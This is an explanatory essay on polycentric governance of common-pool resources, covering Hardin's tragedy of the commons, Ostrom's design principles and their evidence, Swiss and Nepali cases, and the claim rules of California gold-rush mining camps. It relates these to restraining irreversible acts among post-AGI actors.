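# Polycentric governance of global commons as an alternative to central authority

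## Commons, polycentric governance and the problem of restraint

In polycentric governance, many formally independent bodies make decisions about the same domain and take each other into account through competition, agreements or shared ways of settling disputes. Central authority is the opposite arrangement, in which one body can make and enforce rules for every actor in the domain. Political scientists introduced the idea of polycentric governance in 1961 to describe the many local governments of American metropolitan areas. Elinor Ostrom, who received the 2009 Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences, applied it to fisheries, forests and irrigation systems governed by their users, and later to climate change.

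Polycentric governance might also be useful if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people do, puts very powerful technology in the hands of many states, firms and other groups. Some philosophers hold that humanity should then put off any permanent decision about its future until it has worked out what is worth wanting. This delay would fail if one capable actor declined to wait. A world government could perhaps enforce it, and polycentric governance might do so without a central authority.

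### Common-pool resources

*The Drama of the Commons* (Dietz, Dolšak and colleagues, 2002) defines a common-pool resource as one that is costly to exclude users from and that each person's use leaves less of for others. Fisheries, groundwater basins and the global atmosphere all fit the definition.

Suppose five herders share a pasture, and each animal sells at the end of the season for $120 minus $1 for every animal on the grass, because crowding leaves them all thinner. If each herder keeps 12 animals, the 60 animals sell for $60 each and every herder earns $720. No other total earns the group more. If one herder adds a thirteenth animal, the price drops to $59. That herder earns $767, a gain of $47, while the other four lose $12 each, or $48 together, so the herder profits even though the group loses $1. The others have the same incentive, and herders can keep earning more by adding animals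 until each has 20. By then an animal sells for $20 and every herder earns $400.

The term "common-pool" describes the grass, not the rules for using it. Under open access, nobody holds enforced rights to the resource, so newcomers can bring their own herds. With nineteen herders instead of five, the same calculation gives 114 animals worth $6 each, and an income of $36 per herder. If the five can keep outsiders away and hold one another to 12 animals each, the pasture is still a common-pool resource, but they now govern it as common property. A government could also own the pasture, or the herders could fence it into private plots.

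Like a common-pool resource, a public good is hard to keep people away from, but one person's use of it takes nothing from anyone else. A weather forecast for the valley serves a sixth herder as well as the first five. Too few people usually pay for public goods, since those who pay nothing benefit anyway (the free-rider problem). Herders on a shared pasture face both overuse and free-riding. Dietz and colleagues point out that the rules governing a common-pool resource are themselves a public good. A limit of 12 animals protects the income of every herder, including one who never helped to draft the limit or pay a guard.

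### Hardin's argument and Ostrom's objection

In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin published "The Tragedy of the Commons" in *Science*. The paper was about population growth, and its model was a shared pasture, an example from lectures that William Forster Lloyd gave at Oxford in 1833. Each herder receives the full value of an extra animal but bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing, so every herder keeps adding animals until the pasture fails. Hardin did not expect conscience to help, because people who hold back would be outcompeted by people who do not. He argued that the solution had to be "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", through either socialism, in which the state owns the resource, or private enterprise, in which individuals own it.

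In the decades after the article, many governments acted on the first of these remedies and took over forests, pastures and inshore fisheries, especially in developing countries. Dietz and colleagues report that the results were sometimes disastrous. The new laws barred local people from continuing to police the resource in their own way, but the state had too few trained staff to replace them. Forests that had been common property in practice now legally belonged to the state, but nobody controlled who used them.

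Elinor Ostrom objected that Hardin had left out a third possibility, in which the users make and enforce rules themselves. In *Revisiting the Commons* (1999), Ostrom, Burger and colleagues called tragedies of the commons "real, but not inevitable" and noted that people have organised to manage shared resources for thousands of years. One of their examples is the grassland where Russia, China and Mongolia meet. Mongolia let its herders keep their traditional group property and seasonal moves between pastures. Russia and China imposed state-owned collectives with permanent settlements, and China later divided the land among households. About three-quarters of the Russian pasture had degraded, compared with more than a third of the Chinese and about a tenth of the Mongolian. The countries also differed in how much their herds moved, and herds that stay put damage grass more, so the figures don't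 isolate the effect of property rules. They are still evidence against the belief that shared grazing must have the worst outcome.

Hardin (1998) later conceded, in *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons*, that the original essay's biggest mistake was omitting the word "unmanaged". On that reading, Hardin and his critics agree that a valuable resource under open access is heading for ruin. They still disagree about who can manage such a resource, since Hardin still listed only socialism and private enterprise, and added that either might fail.

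Much of the remaining disagreement is about the circumstances in which users meet. According to Dietz and colleagues, Hardin's predictions hold when people make a single choice and cannot talk to each other, but need not hold when the same people meet repeatedly with no known last round, or when they can communicate. Villagers whose grandchildren will graze the same land are an example of repeated meeting. Ostrom identified eight features, known as the design principles, from long-lasting cases of this kind.

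### The 1961 definition and the studies behind it

The word "polycentric" entered this debate from an argument about city government. A typical American metropolitan area contained dozens of cities, counties and special districts. Reformers considered this patchwork pathological and wanted to merge it into one large government, sometimes called "Gargantua". Vincent Ostrom (Elinor's husband), Tiebout and Warren (1961) replied that nobody should call the patchwork pathological before studying how it worked. They called it polycentric, meaning that it had "many centers of decision making that are formally independent of each other". In their view, such centres form a system to the extent that they take each other into account as competitors, enter into contracts and joint ventures, or use a central mechanism to resolve conflicts. Whether a particular set of governments does any of this is an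 empirical question.

The definition therefore never excluded a centre. In *Beyond Markets and States*, the published version of her Nobel lecture, Elinor Ostrom (2010) quotes the original phrase, "recourse to central mechanisms to resolve conflicts". When Vincent Ostrom (1991) reprinted the paper in *The Meaning of American Federalism*, the phrase had become the weaker "mediating mechanisms". The difference matters for polycentric governance on a global scale, where no court has compulsory jurisdiction over every state.

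The three authors knew their system would struggle with problems like smog. Competition between cities works well for services whose effects stay inside city limits, such as street sweeping. But a city that enforces pollution rules alone puts its own firms at a disadvantage, so each city uses its neighbours' failure to act as an excuse for its own. For such cases, the paper called for governmental mechanisms broad enough to cover the whole problem, with sanctions if necessary.

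The main example was water in southern California. Towns that pumped from the same underground basins took their disputes to the state courts, whose decisions set many of the region's basic water management policies. Los Angeles built the first large aqueduct on its own and required neighbouring areas to join the city if they wanted the water. Resentment of those terms blocked any further project that lacked consent. Many cities then negotiated the next aqueduct, from the Colorado River, and created a new water district to build it. The chapter in Vincent Ostrom's book shows that such informal bargaining worked only while the parties were close to unanimous, because each local government could veto what it disliked.

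Elinor Ostrom's first fieldwork followed a group of private and public water producers who had pumped so much from a shared coastal basin that seawater was seeping in. They met monthly in a private association, faced each other in court, and asked the legislature and then the voters for a special district to replenish the basin. Other researchers studied water agencies elsewhere in California during the 1960s and also found that many agencies without a clear hierarchy had worked out productive arrangements.

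In the 1970s Elinor Ostrom and colleagues tested the case for Gargantua, a single metropolitan government, more systematically by studying police forces. They compared large and small departments that served similar neighbourhoods in Indianapolis, Chicago and St. Louis, and other researchers repeated the work in Grand Rapids and Nashville. No large centralised department outperformed the smaller ones across the set of indicators. A further study of 80 metropolitan areas found that two departments seldom duplicated a service for the same residents. The most efficient departments also produced more from the same inputs in areas with many departments than in areas with few. Radio communication and crime laboratories, however, were more efficient where a few producers served the whole area. Ostrom concluded that a complex system is not necessarily a chaotic one.

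These findings refute a general presumption in favour of merging governments. However, they concern the quality of services, and every city in the sample operated under state law, with state courts to hear its disputes. Not all the mechanisms that Ostrom credits for the results carry over to global dangers, either. Small cities monitor performance and costs more closely, and a community can drop a contractor that serves it badly. Dissatisfied residents can also move to another town, but moving would not protect them from a global harm.

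Elinor Ostrom's *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change* (2010) compared the belief that only a global body can address climate change with the earlier belief that only a metropolitan government could address urban problems. Households, cities and states can cut emissions now, often for local reasons such as lower fuel bills, and the cuts add up. Ostrom still called global efforts a necessary part of the long-term solution. The argument suits climate change because emissions accumulate gradually, so a country that cuts its own does some good even if others refuse.

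### The long reflection and acts that cannot be undone

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed a kind of restraint that may be worth very little if only some people comply. In *The Precipice* (2020), in a passage quoted at the start of the essay *For A Deep Reflection*, Ord imagines that humanity has reached existential security, meaning that its long-term potential is safe from destruction. It could then take its time to consider which future would be best. Ord calls this period the long reflection. The entry *Long reflection* on the Effective Altruism Forum lists several guesses about its length. Ord's is centuries or more, Hilary Greaves and colleagues suggested perhaps tens of thousands of years, and MacAskill has mentioned a million.

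Ordinary life, trade and politics could continue throughout. The proposal asks people to hold back from irreversible acts, meaning those whose main effects nobody can undo. The standard example is settling other star systems, which the Global Priorities Institute's research agenda also uses, as excerpted in *Quotes about the long reflection*. An actor that sends out fast probes to claim distant stars takes resources that nobody else may ever recover, and if others send probes in reply, the division of space could depend on who launched first. Another example is releasing a self-replicating technology, a machine or organism that builds copies of itself from whatever it finds, because recalling it would mean finding every copy. A third is a group seizing permanent power by using its technological lead to suppress all later challengers.

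Ord places the long reflection after existential security, which assumes that much of the problem of restraint has already been solved. Humanity would not be secure if any of twenty governments or companies could still release a lethal replicator. Restraint would have to begin earlier, as soon as there are many post-AGI actors (states, firms, communities or AI systems with the abilities that advanced AI brings).

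Restraint itself is the shared good. As long as every actor holds back, all of them keep their options, including those that did nothing to restrain the others. An actor that breaks the restraint gains the stars, the profit or the lead for itself, while everyone loses the options. Holding back alone does not help much, because if rivals go ahead, the options close anyway and the actor also gives up its share of the gains, like a herder who keeps 12 animals among neighbours who keep 20.

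Hardin thought one offender was enough to spoil even a pasture. In an encyclopedia entry for Econlib, he wrote that "a single nonangel in the commons spoils the environment for all", first by profiting at the expense of the others and then by tempting them to do the same. This can overstate the immediate damage. In the earlier example, if four herders keep to 12 animals each and the fifth runs 36, the most profitable number, the four still earn $432 each. That is less than the $720 they would earn if all five kept to 12, but more than the $400 they would earn if nobody held back. With a self-replicating technology, the others may have no such protection, because the first release can determine the outcome for everyone.

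A single ruler would be one way to restrain every actor. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. The term is broader than "world government". It covers a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, and even a moral code that is self-enforcing because its followers favour each other. Polycentric governance is therefore not always distinct from a singleton, since many independent communities that all kept such a code could count as one. It differs more clearly from central authority, in which one body makes the rules and enforces them on everyone.

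Polycentric governance would have to restrain every capable actor for centuries without a central authority, or with one limited to narrow tasks. If a herder brings one animal too many to a shared pasture, the herder can take it home and the others can impose a fine and carry on as before, but a fine cannot bring back a probe that has left the solar system. The governing centres would therefore need to notice preparations for a launch while they are still reversible, and at least one centre would need the power and the will to intervene.

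## How local commons institutions work, and the evidence for them

The rules that protect a commons are themselves a public good, so each user has little reason to help supply them. By this logic, herders who are too selfish to limit their own animals should also be too selfish to draft or enforce a limit. Ostrom (2000) points out in *Reformulating the Commons* that conventional theory therefore predicts no self-governed commons.

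Many communities nevertheless do all of this. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom compared institutions that had lasted for generations, including those of villages in Switzerland and Japan and irrigation communities in Spain and the Philippines. Their specific rules had little in common, but the institutions followed most of the eight design principles.

### The summer pastures of Törbel

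Törbel is a village in the Swiss canton of Valais. The anthropologist Robert Netting did fieldwork there in the early 1970s and described it in *Balancing on an Alp* (1981), one of Ostrom's sources. The villagers farm their own plots but share the high pastures where their cattle spend the summer. Written rules dating from 1483 bar non-citizens from sending animals there, limit how many each member of the commune may graze, and require members to contribute labour every year.

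The rule limits grazing indirectly by allowing each family to send only as many cows to the mountain pasture as it can feed through the winter. Villagers can apply it without measuring the grass, and nobody can profit by buying extra cattle in spring and selling them in autumn. The size of the village herd depends on how much winter fodder the farms produce, so the rule protects the summer pasture only if the pasture can support at least that many animals.

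Checking that people follow the rules takes little effort. According to *Governing the Commons*, herdsmen looked after all the cows together, and the cows had to be counted anyway because each family's share of the summer's cheese depended on how many it had sent. A village official fined anyone who sent more cows than the limit allowed and kept half the fine, which gave the official a reason to enforce the rule.

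The villagers ran their irrigation channels in a similar way. Global Geneva's *the swiss commune that changed ecology* reports that nobody owned the channels, and that each person along the route could take water in return for a few days of maintenance a year. Few people could read a timetable, so water use in Törbel could begin when the first sunlight touched the Weisshorn, a nearby peak, according to House of Switzerland's *The Swiss village that changed ecology*.

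Some of this success may owe as much to the village's social structure as to its rules. Swissinfo quotes Netting's finding that for at least seven centuries Törbel had no resident aristocracy and no recognisable group of landless workers. Neighbours with similar farms probably find it easier to agree on a fair share. Other alpine communities have had more trouble. Landolt and Haller (2011), in *Alpine Common Property Institutions under Change*, studied both successful and unsuccessful cooperation among farmers in the canton of Grisons, and called for a review of the "robust image" of such institutions.

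### The eight design principles

The first principle is clear boundaries around the resource and the group entitled to use it. If outsiders can bring in cattle, every cow that members keep off the grass makes room for an outsider's. Boundaries also make monitoring possible, because a guard who knows the members can recognise an intruder. Boundaries can be flexible. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) cites herders in the African Sahel whose territories overlap and who negotiate access to the shared zones case by case.

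The second principle is that restrictions should fit local conditions and that what people take out should be roughly proportional to what they put in. Members are more likely to follow rules that make sense to them. Irrigation communities in the Taos Valley of New Mexico normally divide both water and work according to how much land each member owns. In a drought they change the formula so that everyone gets enough water to survive. The Nepali municipality of Dhulikhel banned all harvesting of forest products, including the leaf litter and fallen twigs that villagers had traditionally collected. Compliance was very low and the forest came under heavy pressure.

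Under the third principle, most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them. Users often know things that a distant official does not, such as which ditch has silted up. Ostrom adds that people who think they lose more than they gain from the system, and who cannot get a hearing, may start to cheat. Others then follow, and enforcement becomes very expensive or the system fails.

Even people who support a rule may be tempted to break it while everyone else obeys. The fourth principle is therefore monitoring, by people who are users themselves or who answer to the users. Some communities can do this with little extra effort. In one Peruvian irrigation system, farmers water one section of land before moving to the next, which makes it easy to see anyone taking water out of turn. Other communities hire guards, and it matters who pays them. The users of Jylachitti Forest in Nepal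 paid two guards from household contributions and supervised their work. In the Dhulikhel forest, the local authorities paid the guards and the users did not supervise them. By the end of the study, people there were starting to take too much timber.

The fifth principle is graduated sanctions, which start small and increase for repeated or more serious violations. A mild first penalty shows everyone that somebody is watching, without antagonising the neighbour who broke the rule.

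Monitoring and penalties both depend on agreement about what the rules mean. Herders who accept a limit of 12 animals may still disagree about whether a calf counts. If some interpret the rule in their own favour, others lose the will to comply, even though nobody set out to cheat. The sixth principle is quick and inexpensive access to a local forum for such disputes. Around Valencia, on Spain's east coast, farmers take irrigation disputes to a court of eight fellow farmers, one for each main canal. Water users elect the court's members for two-year terms, as Dispute Resolution Germany describes.

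The seventh principle is that governments do not challenge the users' right to make their own rules. Without it, anyone who loses a local vote can ask a higher official to overturn the result. The principle assumes an authority above the users that can protect or wreck their institution, and states have no such authority above them.

The eighth principle, nesting, applies to resources too large for one group. Smaller bodies operate inside larger ones. Farmers on each branch canal can settle daily matters face to face, while a body for the whole system deals with harm that farmers on one branch cause to those on another.

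### Farmers and governments compared

Irrigation in Nepal allows a fairly direct test, because farmers have long had the authority to build and run their own canals, while a government agency runs others. Ostrom and colleagues report W. F. Lam's comparison of 97 farmer-owned systems with 21 government-owned ones. Lam measured cropping intensity, which is 100% when farmers use all the land in a system for one full season and 300% when they use it for three.

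Cropping intensity in the farmer-owned systems averaged 246% at the head of the canals, where the water arrives first, and 237% at the tail, a gap of 9 percentage points. In the government-owned systems it averaged 208% at the head and 182% at the tail, a gap of 26 points. Water reaches the tail only if people upstream leave some of it, so the smaller gap in the farmer-owned systems is the comparison's best evidence that upstream farmers there took less water than they could have.

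The farmers achieved this with simple structures of mud, stone and trees, whereas the government systems had headworks of concrete and steel. In a regression that controlled for the size of the system, the slope of the land, variation in farmers' income and other sources of water, both government ownership and modern headworks were associated with less water reaching the tail end. This may be because a mud weir needs frequent rebuilding, so upstream farmers depend on the labour of downstream farmers and have a reason to leave them water. A permanent weir would remove that reason. At Chiregad, the government replaced five farmer-owned systems with one modern system, whose designers had not studied the farmers' rules. The new system has never delivered water consistently to more than two of the villages.

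Lam also compared 150 Nepali irrigation systems on their physical condition, water supply and agricultural productivity. Farmer-governed systems did significantly better on all three, and the form of governance explained more of the variation than the terrain, the size of the system or the number of farmers. But the study was not randomised, and the government agency may have taken on sites that were more difficult in ways the controls missed.

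The comparison of Mongolian, Russian and Chinese grasslands points the same way, but it covers only three units.

Dietz, Ostrom and Stern (2003), in *The Struggle to Govern the Commons*, contrast two fisheries in Maine. Lobster fishers strongly influenced the state's rules, and compliance was very high. For ground fish such as cod, officials based the rules on models that the fishers did not believe, and compliance was relatively low. The ground fishery declined while lobster catches grew. Dietz and his co-authors think the lobster rules kept the fishery from being destroyed but probably did not cause the sharp rise in catches after 1986. They also report that neither government, private nor community ownership consistently keeps forests from deteriorating.

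### The principles across published cases

Cox and colleagues looked for studies published after *Governing the Commons* that were relevant to the principles, even if the studies didn't mention them. They found 91 studies and extracted 77 detailed cases. They counted a case as a success if its source reported good long-term environmental management, and as a failure if collective action had clearly broken down. They split three of the principles in two, making eleven items, and recorded whether each was present. They left an entry blank if the source's information was missing or unclear, so the number of usable cases ranges from 22 to 63, depending on the item.

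| Design principle | Successes among cases that had it | Successes among cases that lacked it |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around users | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| Clear boundaries around the resource | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| Rules that fit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Users take part in changing rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
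| Monitors present | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| Monitors accountable to users | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| Local conflict resolution | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| Recognised right to organise | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| Nested institutions | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

Success was more common in cases where a given item was present, and the association was statistically significant at the 5% level for every item except nesting, which narrowly missed it. Accountable monitors had the strongest record, with success in 27 of 28 cases, compared with 32 of 42 for monitors of any kind. Success was therefore more closely associated with monitors being accountable than with their simply being present. Recognition by governments and nesting had some of the weakest associations. Both principles concern a group's relations with the bodies around it, which any worldwide system would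 depend on. However, few cases lacked either feature, so there is little data for judging their effect.

Cox and colleagues tested each item separately, so they could not say which combinations matter. Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, recoded 69 of the cases (25 forests, 24 irrigation systems and 20 fisheries). They also set a stricter standard, counting a case as a success only if it showed neither ecological decline nor problems of conflict and trust. Successful cases had an average of 8.7 of the eleven items, and unsuccessful ones had 4.3.

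The study used qualitative comparative analysis, a method that applies Boolean logic to identify which sets of conditions go with an outcome. No single item was enough for success. The two halves of the second principle, local fit and proportionality, separated successes from failures most clearly in all three sectors, and graduated sanctions raised the odds of success. The importance of other items depended on the resource. Clear membership rules mattered more for fish, which move around and are hard to watch, while accountable monitors mattered more for forests and irrigation.

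The method needs complete information, which only 27 of the 69 cases had. Eleven yes-or-no items can combine in 2,048 ways, and 27 cases can show at most 27 of them. Baggio and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on all 69 cases, treating missing items first as absent and then as present. The results varied enough that they warned against reading any one combination as a general recipe. It is safer to conclude that institutions with most of the principles do much better than those with a few.

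*What Motivates Individuals or Groups to Engage in Commons Initiatives?* (Aggrey, Pedrazzini and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on why people take part.

### Problems with the evidence

Ostrom derived the principles from existing case studies and measured success by survival over long periods, as *Governing the Commons for two decades* (Berge and van Laerhoven, 2011) explains. A study of survivors alone cannot show whether the communities that failed had the same features. The later reviews are better in this respect. Of the 63 cases in which Cox and colleagues could judge the boundaries around users, 30 were failures. But researchers still chose which cases to write about, and they are unlikely to study a group that fell apart after two seasons. *An Analysis of the Global Applicability of Ostrom's Design Principles* (Gari, Newton and colleagues, 2017) lists the performance of young institutions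 among the gaps in earlier reviews.

An institution can also last for reasons unrelated to how well it manages the resource. *Water as a Collective Responsibility* (2013) attributes the survival of Valencia's water court partly to its importance as an expression of regional identity.

Valencia also raises doubts about the accuracy of the cases. Garrido (2011), in *Las instituciones de riego en la España del este*, examined the Spanish irrigation communities in Ostrom's sample and concluded that some of the eight principles were sometimes missing. He reports that most Spanish specialists disagree with the works Ostrom relied on, which portrayed the communities as democratic or held that irrigators could change the rules themselves. Sanchis Ibor (2016), in *Las instituciones intercomunitarias de gestión colectiva del riego*, adds that local oligarchies often controlled the communities. If the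 critics are right, one of the best-known successes lasted for centuries with little of the third principle, which weakens the claim that long-lived institutions need it.

Coders face a similar difficulty because they work from accounts by people who already knew how the case had turned out, and who were more likely to mention a lack of guards if the forest had been lost. When their own impression of a case differed from its author's, Cox and colleagues followed the author. This limited the coders' bias but preserved any bias in the original account. Baggio and colleagues compared their codes with the earlier ones and concluded that the field needed better coding guidelines.

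Researchers also disagree about what success means. Barnett, Partelow and colleagues (2020), in *Defining Success in the Commons*, reviewed 45 syntheses of commons research and found that most defined success in a single dimension, usually the productivity or biodiversity of the resource. Most did not specify which social groups the success was for. An oyster cooperative in Connemara, Ireland, appears as a failure in both of the reviews above because it never rebuilt the native oyster stock, but it achieved a hidden aim of its members by keeping fish farms out of their fishing grounds. Conversely, a village that protects its own forest by cutting its neighbour's could wrongly count as a success, although the total loss of trees is the same. When the goal is to prevent global harm, success depends on the effect on outsiders.

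The hardest problem is telling whether the principles cause success or merely accompany it. One study in Cox and colleagues' review found that forests in the Indian Himalaya were in better condition where villagers hired a guard for more months. Another, of 95 community forests in India, found that forests with guards were in worse condition, and concluded that villagers hire guards when a forest is already in poor condition. Favourable circumstances could also produce both good rules and good results. The political scientists Sara Singleton and Michael Taylor argued that Ostrom's successful cases were all communities of "mutually vulnerable actors", and that this explains why they could adopt the principles.

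Laboratory experiments avoid some of these problems because the experimenter assigns the conditions. Ostrom reports that people who play a commons game and can talk to each other reach agreements, keep them, and come much closer to the best joint result than theory predicts. This supports one mechanism behind the principles, but it does not show that a complete institution would last for a century.

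### Conditions that favour self-governance

Ostrom describes the decision to organise as a comparison of costs and benefits. A user has reason to support new rules only if

B_new − B_old > C1 + C2 + C3

where B_new and B_old are the expected benefits under the new and old rules, C1 is the cost of negotiating the change, C2 the short-term cost of adapting to it, and C3 the long-term cost of monitoring and upkeep. The group adopts the rules if this holds for enough members to carry the decision, whether that takes one leader, a majority or everyone.

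In the earlier pasture example, five herders who agreed on 12 animals each would raise their incomes from $400 to $720, so each could spend up to $320 a season on making the agreement work. Nineteen herders who agreed on the same total of 60 animals would each earn about $189 instead of $36. Together they would gain $2,916, compared with $1,600 for the five, but each would gain only about $153. Whether the larger group organises depends on how its costs grow, since nineteen herders can split a guard's wage more ways but will probably take longer to agree.

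Field studies of group size have produced mixed results. Researchers found no relationship between the number of farmers and performance in 37 farmer-run irrigation systems with up to 300 members, or in the Nepali systems with up to 475. The smallest forest groups were less able to provide enough monitoring than those of moderate size. Ostrom's working hypothesis is that performance rises and then falls as groups grow.

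In their 2003 review, Dietz and colleagues list other conditions that make governance easier. It is easier when users can readily monitor the resource and each other, and trees are easier to monitor than fish. It also helps when the resource, the population and the technology change at a moderate pace, and when people meet often, can easily keep outsiders away, and support enforcement. Few places meet all of these conditions. Rapid change is a particular threat because rules that suited one technology may not restrain people who have a better one. Advanced AI could make such changes frequent.

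How much users depend on the resource also matters. Subsistence fishers need their local waters to stay productive, while an industrial fleet can overfish them and move on. Several studies in Cox and colleagues' review link closer ties to markets with weaker cooperation or depleted resources, perhaps because people with other sources of income have less to lose. Post-AGI actors might differ in the same way. A firm or state that expected a decisive advantage from breaking a restraint would have little need for the others' cooperation afterwards.

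Timing is another obstacle. Ostrom expects users to organise only after they have seen substantial scarcity, since rules are not worth the effort while a resource is abundant. Herders can watch the grass thin for several years and still have time to agree on a limit. But if a single act can do permanent damage, people would have to agree on rules before seeing any harm.

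## Making claims before the state arrives: mining camps and claim clubs

Törbel's villagers had centuries to adjust their grazing rules and expected their descendants to live by them. The gold miners who arrived in California in 1849 had a few months to make theirs, and most of them were strangers to one another who hoped to go home rich. A limit on cows can keep a pasture productive indefinitely, but gold doesn't grow back, so a rule about it can only settle who digs it up and how quickly.

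The miners had no working government to turn to. James Marshall found gold at a sawmill in January 1848, nine days before the treaty in which Mexico ceded California to the United States. That February Colonel Richard Mason, the American military governor, abolished the Mexican procedure for acquiring mining rights without replacing it. Federal law gave private miners no way to acquire rights on public land either, so they were trespassers until 1866, as Umbeck (1977) explains in *The California Gold Rush*. Mason could hardly have evicted them, because his soldiers earned $7 a month and many deserted for the goldfields. By the end of 1849 California had about 107,000 inhabitants.

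### A gold district in 1850

In the spring and summer of 1848, miners dug wherever they liked. When one man struck gold while making a hole for a tent pole, some forty others immediately began digging around him. Customs soon developed. At one river bar that November, a miner who had cleared the topsoil from a patch had a right to what lay beneath it, and tools left in a hole came to mean that its owner would be back. McDowell (2012), in *Gold Rushes Are All the Same*, compares this right to a customer's hold on an armchair in a coffee shop, where a coat left on the seat will keep it for a few minutes, but not for long if the place is crowded.

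Miners made their written rules at meetings. Umbeck quotes a forty-niner who described how one new camp came to hold its first meeting. Within a week of the discovery, fifteen or twenty men were at work, and two who had dug close together were quarreling over the size of their claims. Friends of one man passed word around the camp, which by then had more than fifty people. The miners met in the evening, elected a chairman, marked out a district about three miles long and two miles wide, and agreed how much ground each person could hold.

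The miners of Jacksonville, on the Tuolumne River, adopted their code in front of a store on 20 January 1850. Each miner could claim a strip 12 feet wide, running from the hillside to the middle of the river. In the same county, the *Mining Laws of Chinese Camp*, from September 1850, allowed claims 20 feet square and required claimants to dig a ditch two feet wide and one foot deep around their ground. Miners elsewhere marked their claims with wooden stakes and a written notice.

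At Jacksonville a claim lapsed if its holder left it unworked for more than a week, unless the holder was sick. When high water covered the ground, a pick, shovel or bar left in place was enough to hold the claim. If someone stole the tool, the miner could keep the claim by proving that the tool had been there. Nobody could hold two workable claims at once.

Many districts also appointed a recorder, who entered claims in a book. Under a later code, from the Kelsey district in 1856, a miner had to register a new claim within five days, for a $1 fee, or forfeit it. McDowell thinks miners largely ignored registration rules.

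At Jacksonville, the alcalde, a magistrate whose office survived from Mexican rule, heard disputes between miners if both parties wanted him to. Otherwise a jury did. In other camps, according to Charles Shinn's admiring history *Mining-Camps* (1885), the miners assembled and either chose a judge and six or twelve jurors or settled the matter by voice vote. A typical case was about whether someone had lost a claim through absence. At Jacksonville, the penalty for stealing less than $100 worth of goods was a shaved head and eyebrows and a day to leave camp, and the penalty for stealing more was hanging.

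Other early codes covered mostly the same subjects. Clay and Wright (2012), in *Gold Rush Legacy*, tabulate 52 codes from 1850 to 1852. All of them set the size of a claim, 47 limited how many claims a person could hold by occupying them, and 42 required holders to work their claims. Only 24 dealt with disputes, four defined abandonment, and one included a procedure for changing the rules. Where a code had no rule, miners apparently relied on custom.

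These districts met several of Ostrom's design principles within months of the first crowds arriving: clear boundaries, neighbours who could watch each other, cheap local courts and a say for miners in the rules. But the codes did not limit the total amount of gold the miners took.

### Why the miners agreed

Umbeck, an economist, treats the codes as contracts that miners made once the ground was valuable enough. Under open access, new arrivals would compete away the surplus from the gold, as extra herders did on the pasture. Exclusive plots preserve the surplus, but miners must spend time negotiating and guarding them. Umbeck assumes that the value of this time starts above zero and rises with the value of the ground, but more slowly.

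Umbeck found no agreements from 1848 that gave individual miners exclusive plots, but found that they were widespread from 1849 on. In 1848 a miner who found a gulch crowded could walk upstream to another, so any one plot had little value. The crowds of 1849 made plots more valuable, which made agreeing on them more worthwhile. Suppose an agreement costs a group $200, plus 20 cents for every dollar the ground is worth. The group breaks even on ground worth $250. On ground worth $1,000, it pays $400 and comes out $600 ahead.

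The exact timing is less certain than Umbeck suggests. Umbeck uses a code from Jackass Gulch as a typical example from the end of 1849, but the *Mining Laws of Jackass Gulch*, which have nearly the same provisions, date from a meeting in October 1852. The miners may have re-enacted an older code. McDowell also traces the first claims to the customs of 1848, before any meeting.

Umbeck explains how miners divided the ground by their ability to use force. Miners adopted all of the nearly 200 surviving codes by majority vote. If miners are about equally good shots, Umbeck reasons, the larger side would win a fight, so a vote gives the same result without one. On one crowded river bar, men without claims outnumbered the holders and voted to cut every claim to 40 feet, and the holders had to accept. In a later book, which McDowell summarises, Umbeck argued that the size of a claim matched what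 its holder could have won by fighting, up to the point where more fighting would take too much time away from mining. On this view, the work rule kept enough men nearby to defend one another.

Zerbe and Anderson (2001), in *Culture and Fairness in the Development of Institutions*, argue that the miners believed in equality, majority rule and rewards in proportion to work before they met. These shared ideas about fairness served as focal points, solutions that people expect each other to choose, so strangers could settle on rules without long bargaining.

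Zerbe and Anderson also point out that Americans hardly ever fought each other over claims. This only slightly weakens Umbeck's theory, which predicts that rational miners will agree on a fight's likely result instead of fighting. McDowell's stronger objection is that once both sides have guns, a miner who tries to enlarge a claim risks being killed. Nobody can weigh that risk against hours of lost digging, so the calculation that was supposed to determine the size of a claim no longer works.

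The crowded bar gives some support to both accounts. The holders gave way because they were outnumbered. But force alone does not easily explain why the majority then let people choose plots in order of arrival, even though this left a great many of its own members with nothing.

McDowell also doubts that fairness explains enough. Americans thought the property rules of the eastern states were fair too, and those rules let people buy as much land as they liked and leave it idle. Miners in the Brazilian Amazon in the 1980s, and in parts of Africa, developed similar claims without sharing the culture of the forty-niners. All these places had gold near the surface that people could dig with cheap tools. Such gold attracts crowds that nobody can keep out, and McDowell infers that the geology determines the form of property. The argument is plausible for small surface claims, though McDowell leaves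 open whether every gold rush produced them.

Clay and Wright question how secure the claims were. Miners were racing to find a few very rich deposits, and most left a spot as soon as they learned it was poor. The usual way to get a claim was to "jump" one, taking over ground whose holder had broken the work rule. People without claims could vote at the meetings, and they had every reason to make existing claims easy to lose. A code from Tuolumne County in 1851 had nine articles. Two limited the size of claims, two limited their number, one set strict rules for marking them, two required the miner to be present and working, and none of the nine committed claim holders to defend one another.

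The result, according to Clay and Wright's original paper, *Order Without Law*, was chronic insecurity and litigation. Umbeck can answer that miners paid thousands of dollars for some claims and spent heavily on ditches that took months to yield anything, which they would hardly have done without some confidence of keeping them. When federal titles became available in 1866, hardly anyone applied. Both sides may be right about different operations. A lone miner in a 12-foot strip could leave after a week and lose little, while a company that had diverted a river had far more to defend and, as McDowell notes, went to court much more often.

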